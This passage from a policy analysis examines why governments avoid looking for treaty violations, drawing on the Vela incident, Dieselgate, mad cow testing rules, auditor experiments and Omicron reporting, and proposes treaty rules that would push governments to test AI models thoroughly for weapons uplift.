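Officials first suspected South Africa, and later Israel. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) explains why an Israeli test would have been a disaster for Carter. He had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months earlier, and a confirmed test would have put him under pressure to impose sanctions on Israel.

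Three scientists who reviewed the data for the CIA in October found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, said he would bet two to one on it. The White House science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed a larger panel under Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Garwin joined it and changed his mind. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion.

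The panel thought it more likely that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown up debris that reflected sunlight, though it could not rule out a bomb. Press (1980) summarised its reasons in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, a secret memo to the head of the CIA. Nobody had found persuasive supporting evidence of an explosion, earlier non-nuclear signals had shared some features of one, and the mismatch between the sensors had never appeared in a confirmed test.

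Many government scientists disagreed. Analysts at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories judged that the data fitted a nuclear explosion. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused the signal at less than one in 100 billion. But that figure depended on particular models of a meteoroid strike, and the contractor whose calculations the DIA used had warned that other models were possible and that it had not had time to reach firm conclusions.

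The Naval Research Laboratory also analysed underwater sounds and traced them to waters near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Its research director, Alan Berman, believed they came from a low-yield nuclear test. But aircraft found no radioactive debris, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. A 2017 study by Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*. A test is probably the better explanation, but no public evidence proves it or shows who carried it out.

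### Did the White House want an inconclusive answer?

Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". *Israel's 1979 Nuclear Test and the U.S. Cover-Up* (Weiss, 2011) makes the fullest case for this view. Leonard Weiss, who advised a senator on nuclear weapons at the time, recalls officials warning him that his reputation would suffer if he kept saying there had been a test. He argues that the panel gave Carter an alternative explanation to cite, and that the White House ignored the navy's report when it arrived.

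One story about Ruina supports Weiss. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, by Cohen and Burr, describes a 2019 conference where a former weapons-laboratory analyst recalled asking Ruina why his panel had not estimated the probability of each explanation. By his account, Ruina replied that his job was to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. A panel with that aim could easily find a possible alternative without showing that it was likely. But this is one man's memory of a conversation in 1985, and Richard Muller, another panel member, said the remark did not represent the views of the rest of the panel.

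Muller found the idea of political pressure insulting. He said the panel's members all believed at first that the flash was a nuclear test, and grew sceptical only as they examined the data. Press also does not seem to have wanted to stay ignorant. Berman (2019) recalls in *The VELA Incident* that Press called him to the White House and briefed him about the event. Press also urged the government to keep searching for evidence, and asked the CIA to keep its detectors sensitive enough to produce occasional false alarms. Uncertainty also hurt Carter politically. Weiss himself points out that an unexplained flash cast doubt on whether America could catch Soviet cheating, just when Carter wanted the Senate to approve a new arms treaty with Moscow.

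John Despres, then the CIA's officer for nuclear proliferation, gave a more convincing account at the conference. He said there was no need to pressure anyone, because the government would have required much stronger proof than the intelligence could supply before it acted, and this was convenient for everybody. The panel's scientists could therefore be honest and still give the White House what it needed. In January 1980, while the panel's conclusions were still tentative, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance used them to restart nuclear talks with South Africa.

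Carter apparently did not believe the panel. He wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly thought Israel had carried out a test. The government kept that belief private, which is closer to concealment than to strategic ignorance.

In 1977, two years before the flash, Carter had come much closer to deliberately not looking. His officials asked Israel for full details of any nuclear cooperation with South Africa. Israel denied helping with weapons and evaded the rest of the question, and Carter decided not to press further for the time being. His nuclear envoy, Gerard Smith, objected in writing, warning that if awkward connections came to light, Washington would find it hard to explain why it had accepted such a guarded reply, and enemies could accuse it of indirect complicity.

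### Do other treaty members want the truth?

Britain also had a reason to prefer that nobody announce a violation of the test ban, which it had negotiated with the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States told Britain about the flash within days, and a British diplomat passed on his government's worry that a leak could harm its talks on the future of Rhodesia. A nuclear official in Moscow doubted whether Washington really wanted to know what had happened, while Soviet diplomats offered to help find out.

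*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, argues that hiding a violation can sometimes protect a treaty. When a government learns that cheating is common, it expects less disgrace if it cheats too. News of a neighbour's secret weapons may also frighten it into building its own. A powerful country that enforces the rules may therefore keep quiet about a violation it cannot stop.

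A simplified version of their model has one enforcer, one violator and one other state that has obeyed so far. Suppose the enforcer gains 10 for each of the two states that ends up obeying, and loses 1 if it has to hide a violation.

| If the enforcer exposes the violation | Score if it exposes | Score if it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The violator stops | 20 | 9 |
| The violator continues, but the other state still obeys | 10 | 9 |
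| The violator continues, and the other state copies it | 0 | 9 |

Hiding a finding is the better choice only when a government expects the exposed state to defy pressure and other states to imitate it. Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American policy towards 13 secret nuclear programmes. They found that the United States had concealed what it knew in five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990), and that these were the five in which it expected both defiance and imitation. It exposed the other eight, sometimes through private talks or deliberate leaks.

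The best example of a government avoiding such a finding is the United States' handling of Israel's nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Arab states would want bombs or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries further away would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed that year to keep Israel's weapons secret.

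The theory fits the history impressively, but not as well as a perfect score suggests. The researchers had to judge from incomplete records how much imitation Washington feared, and another reader might judge some cases differently. They acknowledge that several motives could explain the Pakistani case. In the 1987 papers, the State Department worries mainly about Afghanistan, and Pakistan's programme was hardly a secret after Carter had cut off aid over it. The researchers also reject the simpler explanation that Washington just protected its friends, noting that India and Iraq were not allies.

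Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment can also harm a treaty in the long run. If governments know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they cannot take its silence as evidence that others are complying. Some may start building weapons to counter a rival that never had any. An international inspectorate with less freedom to keep secrets would reassure them more, but it would also expose violators that nobody can stop.

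The argument for hiding violations is weaker for AI. An Israeli bomb in a bunker harms nobody while it stays there, and secrecy may keep Egypt from wanting one too. But a model that gives uplift can help attackers everywhere while governments keep quiet, and other countries cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. A country also could not protect itself from those attackers by releasing a dangerous model of its own. Fear of disgrace could still matter, because if governments learned that most large AI companies had broken the ban, each would find it harder to justify restricting its own companies.

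### Why rivals might leave each other alone

Members of a weapons-assistance ban could keep quiet about dangerous foreign models for a more self-interested reason than Washington had in the nuclear cases, when it was protecting a rule against other countries getting nuclear weapons. The governments best able to expose such a model would probably be backing AI companies of their own, and a government that exposed a rival's model could expect the rival to examine its models in return.

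In the worked example, either government could lose if its rival's experts tested a model that it had left untested. If their testing raised the chance of outside discovery from 20 to 80 per cent, the government's average loss would grow from 9 to 36. It could reduce that loss to about 27 by testing thoroughly and reporting honestly, which would now be better than staying ignorant, but it would still be about 18 worse off than if its rival had left the model alone.

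Two governments in this position would both do better by ignoring each other's models, unless exposing the rival was worth more than 18 to them. They would not need to meet or sign anything, because each could notice that the other had published nothing awkward and do the same. The public in both countries would be less safe, because mutual scrutiny would have made honest testing the best choice for both governments.

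Such a truce could easily break down. A government might value the commercial damage to a foreign competitor at far more than 18, or fear that terrorists would use the competitor's model against its own cities. Retaliation in kind cannot hurt a country without a champion, although a large trading partner could punish it in other ways. Universities and journalists do not have to respect the truce.

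Governments still criticize each other's models, as America and Britain did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. But China could not invoke a treaty penalty in reply. If a ban introduced such a penalty, a sudden fall in published tests of rivals' models would be an early sign that governments had begun to avoid criticizing each other.

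## What has made authorities look harder at industries they wanted to protect?

European governments behaved for years as if they had agreed to leave each other's carmakers alone. A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the European Union until one national authority certifies that it meets safety and pollution rules, a step called type approval. Every other member country then accepts the certificate. Carmakers often applied at home. Germany approved Mercedes, France approved Renault and Italy approved Fiat, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *‘Dirty 30’ diesel cars mostly approved in carmakers’ home countries*.

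In September 2015 the American government accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that detected an official test, cleaned up the exhaust during it, and let far more pollution through on the road.

### Why did European authorities miss the cheating?

The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that no authority in the EU had searched for defeat devices before the scandal, although a 2007 law banned them. Authorities relied on a single laboratory test, which lasted about 20 minutes and always followed the same pattern. Some manufacturers turned down the pollution controls once the engine had been running for about that long, or when the air was colder or warmer than in the laboratory. No authority ran a second test under slightly different conditions as part of an approval, which could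 have shown that something was wrong, though it would not have proved that a car was cheating.

The authorities had good reason to investigate, because they had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. They generally blamed the difference on an unrealistic test, which was partly right. But the European Commission's own scientists had discussed "strange" emissions with colleagues in 2008 and 2010, and their 2013 report raised the possibility of defeat devices. The Commission said it had not acted because it had no clear evidence, but the inquiry rejected this because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought".

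Most of these officials would probably not count as willfully blind under *Global-Tech*, since few seem to have thought cheating highly probable. The standard in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, which is based on what a state should normally have learned, fits them much better.

An authority that tested more strictly also risked losing business, because carmakers could choose which authority to apply to and which testing firm to hire, based on low fees and a relaxed reading of the rules. Transport & Environment (2016) reported that UTAC, the only such testing firm in France, told the inquiry it would have no customers left if it checked what cars did on the road. According to EUobserver's *EU states forsook oversight on car emissions*, several national bodies responsible for checking cars after they went on sale admitted that they did no such checks.

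Governments also delayed a better test, to be done on the road. Six of them, including France, Italy and Spain, prevented the majority needed to approve its first part, and many more held out for looser limits. The version they accepted in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke, at first let new cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, although the legal limit was 80. The inquiry found that some governments had taken one position in public and another in the committee that decided on the test.

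Outside researchers with no carmaker to protect discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions. In 2013 a West Virginia University team working for a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. American regulators then spent more than a year pressing the company for an explanation.

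Volkswagen may have been an easier target because it was foreign, but American regulators were evidently willing to look at their own industry too. They had already caught defeat devices in General Motors' Cadillacs in 1995 and in lorry engines from Caterpillar, Cummins and other manufacturers in 1998.

Even after the scandal, European governments were slow to punish carmakers. By early 2017, according to the inquiry, they had imposed no penalties and withdrawn no approvals. In effect, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, so it would have had to correct its own decision. German prosecutors, who had no role in approving cars, fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018.

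### Did Europe's new rules work?

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since September 2020, requires each EU country to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, and never fewer than five. In countries that run more than five tests, at least a fifth of the minimum must cover emissions. A country that registers 2 million vehicles a year has to test 50, but only 10 of them need an emissions test.

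A reluctant authority could meet that minimum by picking cars it expected to pass. The European Union therefore also requires the Commission to run tests at its own expense and to publish the results with the manufacturer's name. If the Commission hires a testing firm, it can't use the one that did the original approval test.

The Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, which would come to €3 billion for 100,000 cars. But it may not pursue a company over a breach if a member country has already penalised or cleared the company for it in a decision that can no longer be challenged. A government could therefore, in principle, protect its national champion with a small fine or a quick acquittal.

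The Commission must also assess each active approval authority once every five years and publish a summary. By mid-2023 it had neither carried out nor planned any assessments, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024).

The auditors also examined whether authorities were testing the exhaust of cars already on the road, as a separate regulation requires. They visited three countries and compared the number of cars each authority had tested with the legal minimum.

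| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27 of 63 | 42 of 72 | 69 of 108 |
| Italy | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 15 |
| Netherlands | 0 (no minimum stated) | 30 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Germany, which has the most valuable car industry of the three, tested the most cars and came closer to its target each year. It blamed its shortfall on a decision to build and staff its own laboratory, which is a good reason for a delay. Italy said it had been unable to find a contractor, but that excuse weakens with each year that passes without tests. The Netherlands has no large car brand but still missed its target in 2022, so a wish to protect a national carmaker cannot explain all the missed targets. All three countries also had trouble finding suitable used cars during the pandemic.

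The European Commission's own tests have had better results. Its *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023) reported no evidence of a defeat device since 2020. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reported that every car tested in 2023 passed the standard laboratory and road tests, although one failed a durability test. Some cars still polluted heavily under certain conditions, because of engine settings that national authorities had in principle approved.

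Inspections may not have caused this. The road test became compulsory for new models in 2017, and carmakers had seen Volkswagen lose more than €30 billion over the scandal. The Commission's sample was also small, at 50 vehicles by the end of 2021. Outsiders can now test cars too, but the European Court of Auditors warned in an earlier briefing that the high cost might limit how many do.

Older cars remain a problem. Transport & Environment's campaign statement *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary* cites an estimate that up to 19.1 million vehicles on Europe's roads probably still have defeat devices. To deal with them, authorities would have to reopen approvals they themselves had granted.

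Governments have also been reluctant to report on the new system. The European Union required every member country to report by 1 September 2025 on how it was applying the regulation, so that the Commission could evaluate the regulation a year later. Teffer (2026), a Dutch journalist, requested the reports in May 2026 and found that only three countries had sent one.

### How mad cow disease made ignorance expensive

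The international rules on mad cow disease give beef exporters much more reason to test than European countries have with cars, which they can still sell if they skip the tests. The disease (BSE) destroys the brains of cattle and spreads through feed that contains the remains of infected animals. People can catch a fatal form of it from beef products. Britain identified BSE in 1986 and announced the probable link to human deaths in 1996, after which the EU banned British beef.

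The World Organisation for Animal Health classes countries' risk of BSE (mad cow disease) as negligible, controlled or undetermined. A country that cannot show it belongs in one of the first two classes goes into the third, which has the strictest trade conditions. Under the code that applied until 2023, exporters in undetermined-risk countries had to keep the skull, brain and spinal cord of cattle over 12 months old out of their products. In controlled-risk countries the age limit was 30 months, and many beef cattle go to slaughter between those ages.

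A government has reason to look harder when it needs to rule a problem out, because having no known cases helps only if it can also show that it has looked for them properly.

The organisation had to define a proper search, because a government could otherwise test thousands of healthy young animals and find nothing. It used a points system in which a country with more than a million adult cattle had to collect 300,000 points over seven years to show that it could detect one infected animal in 100,000. If infection is that rare, the chance that 300,000 random tests all miss it is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent.

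Points depended on how likely an animal was to reveal the disease. A healthy animal aged between four and seven at slaughter earned 0.2 points, while one of the same age with symptoms of BSE earned 750. A country could reach its target by testing 400 animals with symptoms or 1.5 million that looked healthy. It could still avoid testing the animals most likely to have BSE, but it then had to run far more tests.

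In 2023 the organisation dropped the points. Countries must now show that farmers and vets report suspicious animals and that laboratories test them. This approach is cheaper and suits a disease that has almost disappeared, but it relies more on farmers who may lose money by reporting.

The EU provides the best evidence that compulsory testing finds cases that voluntary reporting misses. In the summer of 2000, EU scientists judged that Germany and Spain probably had BSE, although neither had ever reported a home-grown case. Germany found its first that November, and in January 2001 the EU made tests compulsory for older cattle going to slaughter. Germany found 125 cases that year and Spain found 82. New rapid tests made this testing possible, but both countries had already had BSE while reporting no home-grown cases. Germany's health and agriculture ministers both resigned.

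A country that looks for problems in an industry can still lose export markets when it finds one. In May 2003, Canada announced that one cow had tested positive for mad cow disease, and dozens of countries closed their borders to Canadian beef. Ralph Klein, the premier of Alberta, where the cow had lived, later remarked that a self-respecting rancher would have shot the animal, buried it and kept quiet.

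The United States found its first case of BSE that December, and Japan stopped buying American beef. Creekstone Farms, a Kansas meat company, offered to test all its cattle at its own expense to win back Japanese customers. The Department of Agriculture, which controlled the sale of test kits, refused to let Creekstone have them, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2008. The department argued that the test cannot detect BSE in most young cattle and would give shoppers false reassurance. The science was sound, but larger meat companies also opposed the plan because customers might have expected them to pay for the same tests.

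The risk classes make finding a case less damaging, because a country with good controls can keep its class. The United States moved up to negligible risk in 2013, after finding four cases in ten years. But importers do not have to follow the classes. In September 2021 Brazil reported two cases of a rare form of the disease that seems to arise spontaneously in old cows. Brazil kept its negligible-risk class, but it suspended beef exports to China under an agreement between the two countries, and China did not let them resume until December.

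European law on chemicals places a similar burden on companies, under the slogan "no data, no market". Before 2007, companies had to test newly invented substances but could go on selling about 100,000 that had been on the market by 1981, mostly without new tests, so they lost nothing by staying ignorant about the older ones. Under the REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and larger quantities require more data. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline, in 2018. But about seven in ten of the files that the EU's chemicals agency checked that year lacked important safety information. The agency partly chose files that looked weak, so the share among all files was probably lower. In 2020 the EU raised the proportion of files that the agency must check from 5 to 20 per cent.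 The cattle rules guarded better against thin evidence because they specified how small a problem a country's search had to be able to detect.

### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors?

Companies that must supply safety data can still pick testers who will please them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid.

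The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so an unhappy factory could not withhold it;
- engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements;
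- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

To learn how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to factories that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

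Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

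This is stronger evidence than the history of cars or cattle, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. Random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But auditors became more accurate when the bonus was added in the second year, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four researchers, found much less benefit from inspecting more often. In an experiment, Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random group of factories, and pollution hardly changed. Inspectors were already choosing to visit the factories they suspected most, and the extra visits mostly went to factories with smaller violations that the regulator rarely punished. A minimum number of tests, like the one in Europe's car rules,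 may therefore achieve little if authorities test the wrong cars.

Gujarat's regulator also wanted to know whether its audit system worked. It let outsiders expose the system's failure, and in 2015 it adopted random assignment for its auditors. The experiment shows how to get honest reports from auditors whom the industry used to pay. A government that feared those reports could still appoint auditors at random and ignore what they found, or decline to set up such a system.

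### Smaller fines for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to give companies a reason to look for their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company that finds a violation can avoid most of the penalty. To qualify, it must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another.

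The EPA waives the whole punitive part of the fine if the company found the problem through a systematic audit, and 75 per cent of that part if it found the problem by chance. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $20,000 by not repairing a filter and would normally face a further $100,000 as punishment. If its own audit finds the fault, it owes at most $20,000 instead of $120,000.

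The policy does not cover repeated violations or ones that caused serious harm. A company must also report a problem before the government or anyone else would probably have found it. Companies get no discount for violations they find through monitoring that the law already requires, so the policy rewards only those that look further than they have to.

Thousands of facilities have disclosed violations under the policy, but that does not prove that it worked. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations companies had disclosed with those the EPA had found itself. The disclosed ones were usually less serious. They were more likely to involve missing paperwork and less likely to involve pollution. Companies may have been looking mainly for problems they could safely admit, or keeping quiet about the worse ones.

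Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A discount on a fine is worth little to a company that never expects to be fined. Offering discounts for self-reporting therefore seems to depend on inspections and would be a poor replacement for them.

Their later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), was more favourable. Facilities that had disclosed violations and committed to regular checks later obeyed the law better than similar facilities that had not. The EPA also inspected them less, which was a second reward. Companies that were already improving may have been the most willing to confess, so the policy probably caused only part of the difference.

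In 2008 the EPA offered better terms to companies that reported problems at factories they had recently bought. A new owner can report the previous owner's problems without admitting to a failure of its own, much as Yeltsin could admit in 1992 to a Soviet weapons programme.

The evidence suggests only that leniency gets companies to report small problems, and that it works better when they also fear being caught. This applies less directly to governments. A company's main loss from confessing to the EPA is the fine, which the EPA can waive, but no one can waive the sales an industry loses when its government reports that a product is dangerous.

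### South Africa finds Omicron

In November 2021 South Africa found and promptly reported a new Covid variant, as disease-reporting rules are meant to ensure. Technicians at a private laboratory noticed that some Covid tests were failing to detect one of the virus's genes. A national network of scientists sequenced the samples and found a heavily mutated variant. South Africa reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. The WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

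Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours within a day of the announcement. EU countries followed, and the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region, including Malawi, which had not reported a case. The bans came just before the summer tourist season. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the sequencing work, warned that cancelled flights could leave his laboratories short of the chemicals they needed to study the variant.

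The governments that imposed the bans knew very little about Omicron, but they had a serious argument for not waiting for good evidence, since a travel ban is useful only if it comes early. But the variant was already in Europe. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Britain lifted its bans in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time the variant was spreading fast in both countries.

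The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. They give the reporting state little protection in return. Other states are supposed to avoid restricting travel more than necessary, but they face no penalty for breaking this rule. Governments imposed blanket travel bans even though the WHO advised against them.

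South Africa would have gained little by keeping quiet. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were also finding Omicron that week, so others would have discovered it within a few days at most. South Africa also needed the information to prepare its own hospitals. These reasons still applied after the travel bans, and South African scientists kept looking for new variants. In early 2022 the same network helped identify and report two more forms of Omicron, BA.4 and BA.5.

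The bans may have had more effect on countries that had not yet built such laboratories. A finance minister deciding whether to pay for genetic sequencing could see that South Africa had lost tourists because of it. If she turned the project down, she could give many ordinary reasons, and nobody could tell whether the bans had influenced her. South Africa's neighbours also lost their flights because of its discovery, which gave them a reason to hope that the best laboratory in the region would find less.

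Under the cattle rules, a beef exporter that does not look for BSE counts as a risk until it does. Governments took the opposite approach to Omicron in November 2021, when a distant country that had never looked for the variant could keep its flights even if the variant was already there.

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement that is meant to reward countries for sharing samples of dangerous viruses, including with access to the vaccines that companies develop from them. The members left the details to a later annex. Vaccines would benefit a country that finds a new disease, but they would not replace the income it loses when other countries stop its flights.

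## Which treaty rules would remove the reward for not looking?

A treaty could copy the cattle rules and penalize a government for not knowing. Whether that worked would depend on the government's other options. In the worked example, its payoff was −9 if it did not test its company's model, −10.7 if it ran and reported a thin test, and −24.5 if it tested thoroughly and reported the result honestly. If it tested thoroughly but falsely reported finding nothing, its payoff was −11.0, with the penalty for proven knowledge set at 250 instead of the usual 150.

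A good rule would make the honest thorough test the best of these four choices. Treaty drafters can change the cost of acting on a finding (100), the chance of outside discovery (20 per cent), the penalties, and what happens to an untested model. Suppose first that the company plans to release an open model, so it could not quietly filter dangerous requests afterwards.

### Treat an untested model as dangerous

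The treaty could require a state to restrict any model it has not tested, as if a test had found weapons uplift. A government that did not test would then lose 100 every time, instead of 9 on average.

The government could avoid this by running the cheapest test available, a thin one. A thin test still has a payoff of −10.7, compared with −24.5 for a thorough one, so the government would switch from not testing to thin testing. The public would gain very little, because the thin test misses 90 per cent of uplift.

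The rule would also restrict harmless models. In the example, there is a 70 per cent chance that the model gives no uplift, and a company with a slow government could lose sales through no fault of its own. But a test costs only 2 and a clean result ends the restriction, so the company would have a strong reason to lobby its government for a test, though probably a quick one. The treaty could also let the company go to an approved tester if its government did nothing for, say, 60 days.

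### Set a minimum depth

To stop token testing, the treaty could count a test only if it would probably have found any uplift. A token test would then leave the model restricted, with a payoff of about −100, and the thorough test would be the best honest choice, with a payoff of −24.5.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, offers a useful first draft. Before Anthropic could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards, it had to:

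- identify the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, and argue that it had not missed an important one;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a poor score was not due to a badly designed test;
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version without safety training;
- forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

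A new round of testing was due when a model had improved as much as it would with four times the computing power, or after six months of improvements in technique.

Detailed requirements like these can quickly go out of date. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation. The company dropped that figure a year later because specific methods could become outdated. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026), though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, if a company can fall short of its own rules, a reluctant government could do much worse.

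The treaty could avoid this problem by specifying how good a search must be and leaving the method to the testers, as the cattle rules did. For example, a search procedure might have to find a similar but harmless ability nine times out of ten in a reference model known to have it. A technical committee could replace the reference models every year.

Even with a minimum testing depth, a government could still run an excellent test, find uplift and report none, for a payoff of −11.0 instead of −24.5. Someone other than the state therefore has to run or check the tests.

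Checking a random sample of tests can be enough to deter lying. With a penalty of 250 for a proven lie, a state gains from lying only while the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. Outsiders already create a 20 per cent chance. If inspectors also repeated a random three in ten tests, and were as skilled as the government's own testers, the chance would rise to about 42 per cent.

That assumes the inspectors could prove that the government had lied. If they could not rule out an honest miss, the penalty would be only 150, and they would have to repeat about two-thirds of the tests. Treaty drafters could greatly reduce the inspection needed by requiring testers to keep complete logs, so that inspectors could check what the government had seen.

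### Punish avoidance as if it were knowledge

The treaty could adopt a version of willful blindness and punish avoided knowledge with the same penalty as proven knowledge, 250. This would lower the payoff from not testing from −9 to −15. But the honest thorough test would still pay −24.5 and the secret test −11.0, so on its own this rule would lead a state to test in secret instead of not testing.

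The rule could also encourage thin testing if it covered only governments that ran no test. A thin test would still have a payoff of −10.7, slightly better than secret testing. Drafters would have to count a deliberately weak test as avoidance too, which would reduce its payoff to −16.1.

A large enough penalty could make honesty the best choice. The government saves 100 by hiding a finding and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed 500. That is five times the cost of obeying the treaty, and it is hard to see who could impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

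The ordinary doctrine would not cover a government that estimated the chance of uplift at only 30 per cent. A lower standard could, but it might also unfairly punish a government that had merely been careless or had no qualified staff.

Drafters could make the rule fairer by listing conduct that outsiders can observe, such as cancelling a scheduled test, refusing free help or withholding from testers the model version that doesn't refuse requests. A state could defend itself by giving a good reason when it acted. The rule would then be a useful addition to a treaty that already made concealment unattractive.

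### Make an honest finding cheaper

A government might be more willing to look for uplift if it had less to lose from finding it. The treaty could be more lenient towards a state that reported uplift from its own tests before anyone else raised the matter. If a finding then meant a loss of 40 instead of 100, the thorough test would have the highest payoff, at −8.3, compared with −8.9 for a thin test and −9 for no test.

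Honest testing ranks first here without inspectors, but only narrowly. If the cost fell only to 43, not 40, the thorough test would rank below both the thin test and no test.

Saving the government 60 would also be hard, because the treaty can waive penalties but cannot make customers buy a product that a government has called dangerous. It could keep a notification confidential for a few weeks while the company added safeguards, and it could accept filters and better security instead of a full withdrawal where those were enough.

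Restricting everyone's models equally would probably help most, because customers could not switch to a less careful rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises this problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

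Leniency could let a state confess and carry on as before. The treaty should therefore reduce penalties and publicity for states that report early, but require the same safeguards. Any period of confidentiality should be short, because it would delay warnings to other countries. Companies that reported themselves to the US Environmental Protection Agency mostly admitted to minor violations, so states might likewise report small amounts of uplift and hide the worst cases.

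### Make outside discovery more likely

The treaty could give approved foreign institutes and universities the right to test any covered model, including a version without refusals. It could also protect company employees who report dangerous results, or reward people who find them. If these measures raised the chance of discovery by outsiders from 20 to 60 per cent, the payoffs would be −26.3 for a thorough test, −26.9 for a thin one and −27 for no test. The payoff for secret testing would fall to −39.8.

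The honest, thorough test scores less than 1 above the next best choice, and only because the other choices have become so much worse. A government that looked at these numbers before signing would expect to lose at least 26 whatever it did.

Governments would also worry that foreign testers, especially those from a rival state, might steal trade secrets. The testers could work on the company's own computers and question the model without copying it. They would still learn what the company's next product could do, so a neutral institute would be easier to accept than a rival's. American and British testers did not need permission to examine China's Kimi K3, because its developer planned to release it openly, but testing closed models requires cooperation.

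If outsiders can test an open model only after its release, they will find any weapons uplift too late to restrict the model. The threat of exposure would still give the government a reason to test earlier.

### Triggers that do not depend on a weapons test

A government can delay a finding by not testing a model, but it cannot change how much computing power a company used to train it. The treaty could therefore set a computing-power threshold at which its obligations begin, as the EU's AI Act does. Companies already have to plan both with and without such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the company's voluntary framework does not.

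If the treaty required full restrictions on every model above the threshold, whatever a test showed, the reward for not looking would disappear, because a test result could no longer make the government worse off. The government would lose 100 on each model. A thorough test would subtract another 2 but add an average of 5.4 in security, bringing the total to −96.6, compared with −99.6 for a thin test and −100 for no test.

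But this would restrict every large model, and in the example 70 per cent of them are harmless. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Developers keep making more capable models with the same amount of it, and they can train a small model on a larger one's answers. A company could also stop just short of the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to adjust for better algorithms with a measure called effective compute, but the company described the method as an open research question.

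Scores on general tests, such as coding and science exams, follow ability more closely. Companies also want to do well on these tests, which isn't the case for weapons tests. A developer that made its model look weak to avoid a treaty obligation would lose customers. General scores could still miss small, specialised models trained on genetic data, so the treaty would need a separate rule for them.

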